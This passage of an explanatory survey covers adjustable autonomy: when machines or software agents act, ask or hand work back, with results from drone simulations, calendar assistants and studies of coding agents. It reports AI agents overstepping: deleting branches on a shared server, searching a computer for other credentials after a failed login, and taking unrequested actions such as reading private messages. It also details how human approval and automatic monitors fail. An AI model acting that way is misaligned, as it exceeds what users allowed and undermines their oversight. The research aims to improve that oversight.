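No people have taken part in the tests so far. In the companion paper, a simulated drone with four rotors had to descend to a set height. The "human" was a second control program that corrected errors more aggressively, with a made-up chance of intervening that rose from 0.3 to 0.7 and then fell to 0.4. Over 1,000 runs, the average costs were:

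| Method | Cost | Share of time under "human" control |
|---|---|---|
| The model's switching policy | 40.5 | 56% |
| "Human" always in control | 43.2 | 100% |
| Machine always in control | 45.6 | 0% |
| Switch whenever the error crosses a fixed limit | 55.3 | 41% |

The model's policy therefore had a cost 6% lower than leaving the "human" in control and 11% lower than leaving the machine in control. (The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which contradict its results.) *Flip-Team* also simulates a car keeping to its lane. In that simulation, the policy reduced the worst-case cost by about 19% compared with the machine alone, but by only about 1% compared with the "human" alone.

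Each drone run lasted three seconds, and control switched an average of 1.8 times per run. An ordinary driver needs nearly three seconds to take over once. The tests show that the mathematical method finds efficient points to switch control when its assumptions hold, but a real person could not have followed the plan.

### Can a machine tell when someone needs help?

The fixed error limit did worst in the drone test because it switched control regardless of whether the switch would help or what drawbacks it would have. Banik and Hovakimyan tried only one limit, so a better one might have done well. But the result illustrates a general weakness of simple triggers, which detect a problem without showing who could handle it better.

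A system can also transfer authority based on workload. In a 2009 experiment on supervising uncrewed vehicles, a program began to help when people missed too many changes on a map. This kind of trigger is easy to measure and directly relevant to the job. But help arrives only after performance drops, and people can often keep up their performance for a while by working harder.

Physiological signals might give an earlier warning. In the 1990s Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA calculated how engaged people were from the electrical activity of their brains. Their index divided the strength of beta waves, which are associated with alertness, by the combined strength of the slower alpha and theta waves. When the index fell, the system gave the person manual control of a tracking task, and when it rose, the system automated the task again. The aim was to prevent boredom as well as overload.

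In a 2007 study, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell tested whether such timing improves results. People controlled simulated uncrewed aircraft while a neural network estimated their workload from physiological signals. They performed better when help arrived at moments of high workload than when they had no help or got it at random times. The comparison with random help shows that the timing made a difference, not just the help. The benefit was greater when the researchers set the difficulty level that triggered help separately for each person.

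Outside a laboratory, false alarms are a bigger problem. A person's heart rate can rise because of overload, fear or climbing stairs. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of the minutes in which a person is overloaded and wrongly reports overload in 10% of the others. If the person is overloaded for 5 minutes in every 100, the detector will report overload correctly in 4.5 minutes and wrongly in 9.5. If every report triggered a transfer, about two-thirds of the transfers would be unnecessary.

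Even a perfect overload detector would not be enough to decide who should have authority, because people tend to be overloaded when the situation is difficult, and the machine may be performing poorly then too. It makes more sense to use workload as one input to the calculation than as a trigger for transferring authority. If the person in the worked example is so busy that replies take ten minutes on average instead of five, the machine should take the decision back after 4 minutes instead of 8. It can do this without having to determine whether the person is coping.

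### The numbers are guesses, and they change

All these methods need figures for how soon a person will respond and how good the response will be. The designers of Electric Elves estimated average reply times for a few places and assumed that any reply would be correct. In *Flip Co-op*, Banik and Hovakimyan acknowledge that nobody can directly measure the human probability in their model, and that it may vary with the situation and over time.

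If the machine underestimates how long a person will take to reply, waiting can be worse than not waiting at all. Suppose the machine in the worked example expects a reply in five minutes on average, but the person is at lunch and the average is really 20. If the machine still waits up to 8 minutes, the expected value is 4.9 points, less than the 6 it would have got by acting at once. But the 8-minute deadline limits the loss, since waiting indefinitely would have an expected value of −30.

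When the researchers varied the weights on the main costs in Friday's policy, small changes around the values in use made little difference. Elsewhere in the range, small changes altered the policy sharply, so a designer can't assume that another system will be as robust.

A system can learn the figures from experience. Banik and Hovakimyan propose counting how often a person overrides the machine when there is an opportunity. If someone has overridden it on 12 of 40 opportunities, the estimate of *p* is 0.3. To follow changes in a person's attention, the system can also update its estimate after each opportunity, giving the newest observation a fixed weight. With a weight of 0.1, an estimate of 0.6 falls to 0.54 after one opportunity without an override.

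The number of overrides does not show whether a person is paying attention. Someone may leave the machine alone because they are asleep or because they have checked and are satisfied, and only the second person would step in during an emergency. To tell them apart, the system would have to determine whether an override was needed each time, and if it could do that reliably, it would have less need for human overrides.

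The figures also change because people adapt to the system. Some users of Electric Elves began to arrive a minute or two early, in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting. This was harmless, perhaps even useful, but data collected before the system was introduced no longer described its users.

Other adaptations could do more damage. People who learn that the machine will decide after 8 minutes may stop replying. A system that learns from their silence will then give them less time, and fewer people will answer. Skill can decline in the same way. If the machine makes most of the decisions, the person gets less practice, and the value of their decision might drop from 10 points to 7. A machine that still waits 8 minutes for it can expect 5.6 points, again less than by acting at once. Correcting the figure would shorten the wait to 2 minutes and so give the person even less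 practice. The Electric Elves researchers did not measure either effect. The formula covers only the current decision, so it gives no value to preserving a person's ability to make later ones.

Asking a person many questions at once creates a similar problem. Scerri and colleagues treated each decision separately, but noted that every extra question makes the person less likely to answer the others promptly. If a machine asks 20 questions a day, reply times measured at one question a day will underestimate how long it has to wait.

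One partial remedy is to let people set limits that don't depend on the estimates. Friday's users could, for example, forbid it to move meetings to lunchtime, or to act alone at times when they knew they would be available to decide. Ten such rules, combined from all the users, excluded 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the model. Friday still needed the calculation to choose among the many options that remained. But a user who knows that a mistake in one situation would be unacceptable can rule it out without putting a number on how bad it would be.

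## When should a software agent act, ask or hand work back?

Friday could do only a few things, and its designers had listed them all. An agent built on a language model can search files, write code, send email and spend money, and people now leave such agents working unattended for hours. Like Friday, these agents must repeatedly decide whether to act, ask or hand work back, but usually no one has estimated beforehand the harm each choice could do.

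Deciding when an agent should act, ask or hand work back is in some ways easier than sharing control of an aircraft or a car. The agent often has time to ask, because a half-written report can wait twenty minutes for an answer. It can also undo much of what it does, for instance by restoring an earlier version of a file. But pilots and drivers have rules about who controls what, while someone who tells an agent to "organise my week" has described a result and said almost nothing about which decisions the agent may make.

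### Organising someone's week

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the multi-agent research community, uses this request as its main example. The assistant has access to the user's calendar and email. Moving a routine appointment is probably fine. Cancelling an important meeting may not be, though the calendar software handles both in much the same way. The user will stop finding the assistant useful if it asks about everything, and will stop trusting it if it cancels the wrong meeting.

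Coordinating with other people is harder still. They have their own preferences, and some may exaggerate how busy they are to get a better slot. The assistant must also decide what to reveal. Mentioning the user's hospital appointment on Tuesday would explain the conflict, but the user may not want colleagues to know about it.

Mirsky and colleagues point out that users often authorise an agent to gather information but expect to make the important decisions themselves. The agent may therefore have to wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control, as well as act alone or ask for approval.

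### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy by what it leaves the user to do. They work through one request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy, at five levels:

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises documents on request | Plans and runs the research |
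| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks, and can take over the agent's at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Comments on the plan and findings, but can't take over directly |
| 4. Approver | Chooses the sources and data, and stops only when blocked or before important steps | Supplies passwords and confirms the format of the report |
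| 5. Observer | Does everything | Reads the activity log, and can only switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level independently of its ability. A very capable agent can run at level 1, and a limited one can run at level 5 if it only does calculations in the background. They propose that an outside body certify the highest level an agent will operate at. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has adopted the five levels to rate the risk of agents that companies build for their own use.

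The names of the levels can be misleading. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares them with an older scheme by Morris and colleagues, in which the "consultant" is the AI, which helps only when someone calls on it. In the newer scheme the consultant is the user, and the agent is in charge of the work. Participants in a pilot for a survey of programmers also found the five roles slow and difficult to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a simple scale from close supervision to independent work.

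A single level also works poorly for the busy week. The user might be happy to observe while the assistant moves routine appointments, but want to approve cancellations and collaborate on negotiations. An agent therefore needs a way to choose a level for each action.

### Sorting five actions

Eric Horvitz's rule for the calendar program LookOut can be extended to the choice between acting, asking and handing work back. It weighs the probability that the user wants the action (*P*), the benefit of acting if they do (*b*), the harm of acting if they don't (*c*) and the burden of asking them (*q*).

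The clearer the user's wishes, the closer *P* is to 0 or 1. Reversibility and the cost of an error both affect *c*, because the harm from a mistake that the agent can fully undo is only the trouble of undoing it. With *q* at 1 and invented values for the rest, five actions come out like this:

| Action | Can the agent undo it? | *P* | *b* | *c* | Value of acting | Value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
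| Move a routine appointment | Yes | 0.9 | 5 | 2 | 4.3 | 3.5 | Act |
| Book the airport ride the user requested | Yes, for a small fee | 0.98 | 20 | 10 | 19.4 | 18.6 | Act |
| Cancel an important meeting to make room | Only partly | 0.6 | 20 | 100 | −28 | 11 | Ask |
| Delete old versions of a program from a shared server | No | 0.7 | 5 | 60 | −14.5 | 2.5 | Ask |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | No, once people have read it | 0.05 | 2 | 50 | −47.4 | −0.9 | Refuse |

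The agent shouldn't even propose the public post, because the user is so unlikely to want it that asking would waste time. If the user explicitly requested it, *P* would be close to 1 and the agent could go ahead. The agent should refuse some requests however clear they are, such as a request to delete a colleague's files, because the user has no right to make that decision.

The fourth action comes from an incident log described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A user told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. With the values in the table, the agent would have to be more than 98% sure before deleting the shared branches without asking.

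But the agent could also archive the branches first. If that reduced the harm of a mistake from 60 to 1, acting would be worth 3.2 points and asking 2.5, so the agent should go ahead. Similarly, it can draft an email cancelling an important meeting without sending it. Designers can often remove the agent's need to ask by making the action reversible.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and surveyed another 115. Whether users gave an agent permission depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running. Users had firmer limits on destructive actions and sensitive data.

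### What users allow in practice

Much of the field data comes from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including use of Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

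Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newcomers (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when something goes wrong. That may be right, but Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who disliked delegating may also have given up before their 750th session.

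Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval for an action (11%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%).

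In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take about eight that it can't undo. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and could not always tell whether they were real or part of a test.

An independent survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), is less reassuring about supervision. Of 203 developers who use coding agents, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without looking closely. The figure was almost as high, at 61%, among those who reviewed the agent's code carefully. Code review can't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

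Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to check approval requests less closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve requests without close review (70%, against 43% of the others), perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents. The link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

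How much autonomy developers gave an agent depended more on the developer (28% of the variation) than on the activity, such as testing or planning (2%). A default that suits one user may therefore annoy or endanger another. Developers agreed more about when an agent should check in, with 65% choosing changes to critical or security-sensitive code and 57% choosing ambiguous instructions.

### Do questions improve the result?

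Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested coding agents on 500 real software problems. They gave the agents the full description of each problem, a vague summary, or the summary plus a simulated user who had the full description and could answer questions. Asking questions improved success on the vague problems by up to 74% over not asking. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, solved about 62% of the problems when it could ask, which was 89% of its success rate with full descriptions. It took 75 steps on average when it could ask, compared with 65 with the summary alone.

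These gains depended on the researchers telling the models to ask. Without that instruction, the models generally went ahead without asking. The simulated user also replied at once, never showed annoyance and had information about which files needed changing. The models are now old, so the benefit of asking has probably changed.

Asking more questions sometimes helps, but not always. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that agents writing database queries stopped asking too early, and that making them continue recovered much of the lost performance. But the later questions were less informative, and the user couldn't answer some of them. In *Eliciting Specifications* (2026), one agent questioned a simulated developer and a second model turned the answers into a formal specification. Allowing up to ten questions lowered the success rate when the second model was Claude Sonnet 5. *Asking What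 Matters* (2026), which studied 700 vague software tasks, warns that extra questions can waste the user's time and fill the agent's working context with irrelevant material.

An agent therefore has to recognise when it needs an answer. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent to do this. The agent asked for clarification on about 86% of vague requests, and it correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear requests. Other methods that led to questions at a similar rate were considerably less accurate.

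Real users react to questions differently from simulated users. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that would take two weeks to install when the user needed it within one.

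| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading each answer | 81 s | 55 s |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they were hardly better at telling good answers from bad. They just accepted more of both. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. A question about how to install the lock may have left people feeling that the assistant had taken care of installation. (The reading times exclude the time people spent answering the questions, so they don't show how much time the exchange saved overall.)

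Zheng and colleagues kept the number of faulty answers the same in both groups, but in real use good questions should reduce it. At their acceptance rates for faulty answers, 52% with questions and 39% without, questions lead to fewer accepted faults only if they reduce the number of faulty answers by more than a quarter. The improvements in *Ambig-SWE* suggest that some agents could achieve this on vague tasks. On tasks that were already clear, questions could do more harm than good.

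### Authority without control

A person who must approve every action has complete formal authority over the agent but may have very little control in practice. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but people get used to approving requests when nearly all of them should be approved.

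In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers reviewed requests during a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check, in which a second program reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

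The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the drop was measured across different people rather than in the same people as they tired. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make the automatic check the default. The check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in an earlier test in which the agent had overstepped.

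People did better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed every action for approval. Another had an automatic check that sent them only the doubtful actions. The third set rules beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

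| | Approve everything | Automatic check first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Yan's participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because they read descriptions in plain language, saw at most 18 requests and met an unwanted action at least every few minutes. The automatic check correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to people, but they approved almost half of them, so a check that refers doubtful cases to a person still depends on that person's judgment.

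People who set their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, much as answering questions seems to have reassured participants in Zheng's experiment. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

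Approval requests often give people too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 105 of them, user review was part of the problem. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. Someone who approves the command "python3 setup.py" is agreeing to run whatever the file contains, which the request doesn't show.

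People also give broad permission just to make the requests stop. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" to dismiss requests, and only three read them carefully. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Otherwise, a system that learns from approvals would gain authority because its user was tired.

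The value of asking in the earlier table assumed that the user always answers correctly. Suppose instead that the user approves 86% of unwanted deletions, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. Asking before deleting the old branches is then worth

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 0.86 × 60 − 1 ≈ −13

This is barely better than deleting them without asking, at −14.5. The main difference is that the user has approved the deletion and may take the blame for it.

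One remedy is to ask about larger decisions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, but 3% of its permission requests. Some of those plans probably just needed revision, but users were at least reading them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that plans and displays of changed lines give people the most information, while most requests show only a raw command. But approving a plan doesn't cover actions the plan didn't mention, so the agent still needs limits while it works. These can be narrow, such as allowing it to send email only to addresses within the company.

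Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end. A user who sees a mistaken assumption early can correct it before the agent builds on it.

### Handing work back

Sometimes the user has to do part of the job, not just answer a question or approve an action. The agent may lack a password, the right to sign a contract, or knowledge of what a colleague will accept. In Anthropic's field data, requests for credentials and access accounted for 12% of the agent's stops. Users also take work back by choice. In 7% of interruptions, they wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing or releasing the program.

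Repeated failure is another good reason to hand work back, because an agent that keeps looking for a way around an obstacle may find one that the user would not have allowed. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an agent that couldn't log in to a service began searching the computer for other credentials. In its automatic mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after the check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

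Mirsky and colleagues note that handing a person a decision doesn't help if they lack the time, context or expertise to make it. An agent handing work back after three hours should therefore report what it has finished and changed, what it can't undo and where it got stuck. Unlike a car approaching roadworks, it can usually prepare this report before the user returns.

Feng and colleagues describe an agent that changes its analysis to avoid a tool when the user has no access key for it. This lets the work continue, but the user may receive a weaker analysis than they expected. The agent should tell the user about the change, just as a drone navigator should announce a cancelled target.

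### What carries over from older research

Friday's method of asking, buying time and then deciding suits software agents well. Waiting often does little harm, because the agent can meanwhile work on another part of the job or prepare for both possible answers. Mirsky and colleagues recommend building on this research, but say the models must also account for permissions, reversibility and the uncertain results of using software tools.

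The calculations are harder to reuse. Friday's designers could list the possible states of a meeting and attach a penalty to each mistake, but nobody can do that for an agent that might take almost any action on a computer. Such an agent has to estimate *P* and *c* from language and context, and if it misunderstands the request, even an exact calculation will give the wrong answer.

Bainbridge's warning about people who monitor machines applies to software agents with little change, since supervising an agent also means watching for rare mistakes in work that mostly goes well. People also still need an accurate mental model of the machine. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore. The list specifies which files a version-control program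 should leave out of its records, but it doesn't necessarily stop an agent from reading them. The programmer could unknowingly send passwords to an outside company.

The research on takeovers transfers less well, because a driver has seconds to take control of a moving car, while a user can usually stop an agent and spend an hour reading what it did. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one, so it needs a safe point to stop.

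The theories of joint intention also assume that everyone involved has the same goal. That is roughly true of a user and an assistant, but not of the colleagues with whom the assistant arranges meetings. The assistant can't take these colleagues' statements at face value, as a helicopter pilot in Tambe's simulation could, and it shouldn't tell them everything it has learned about the user. For negotiations, in which the parties may want different things, Mirsky et al. look to research on bargaining, reputation and deception.
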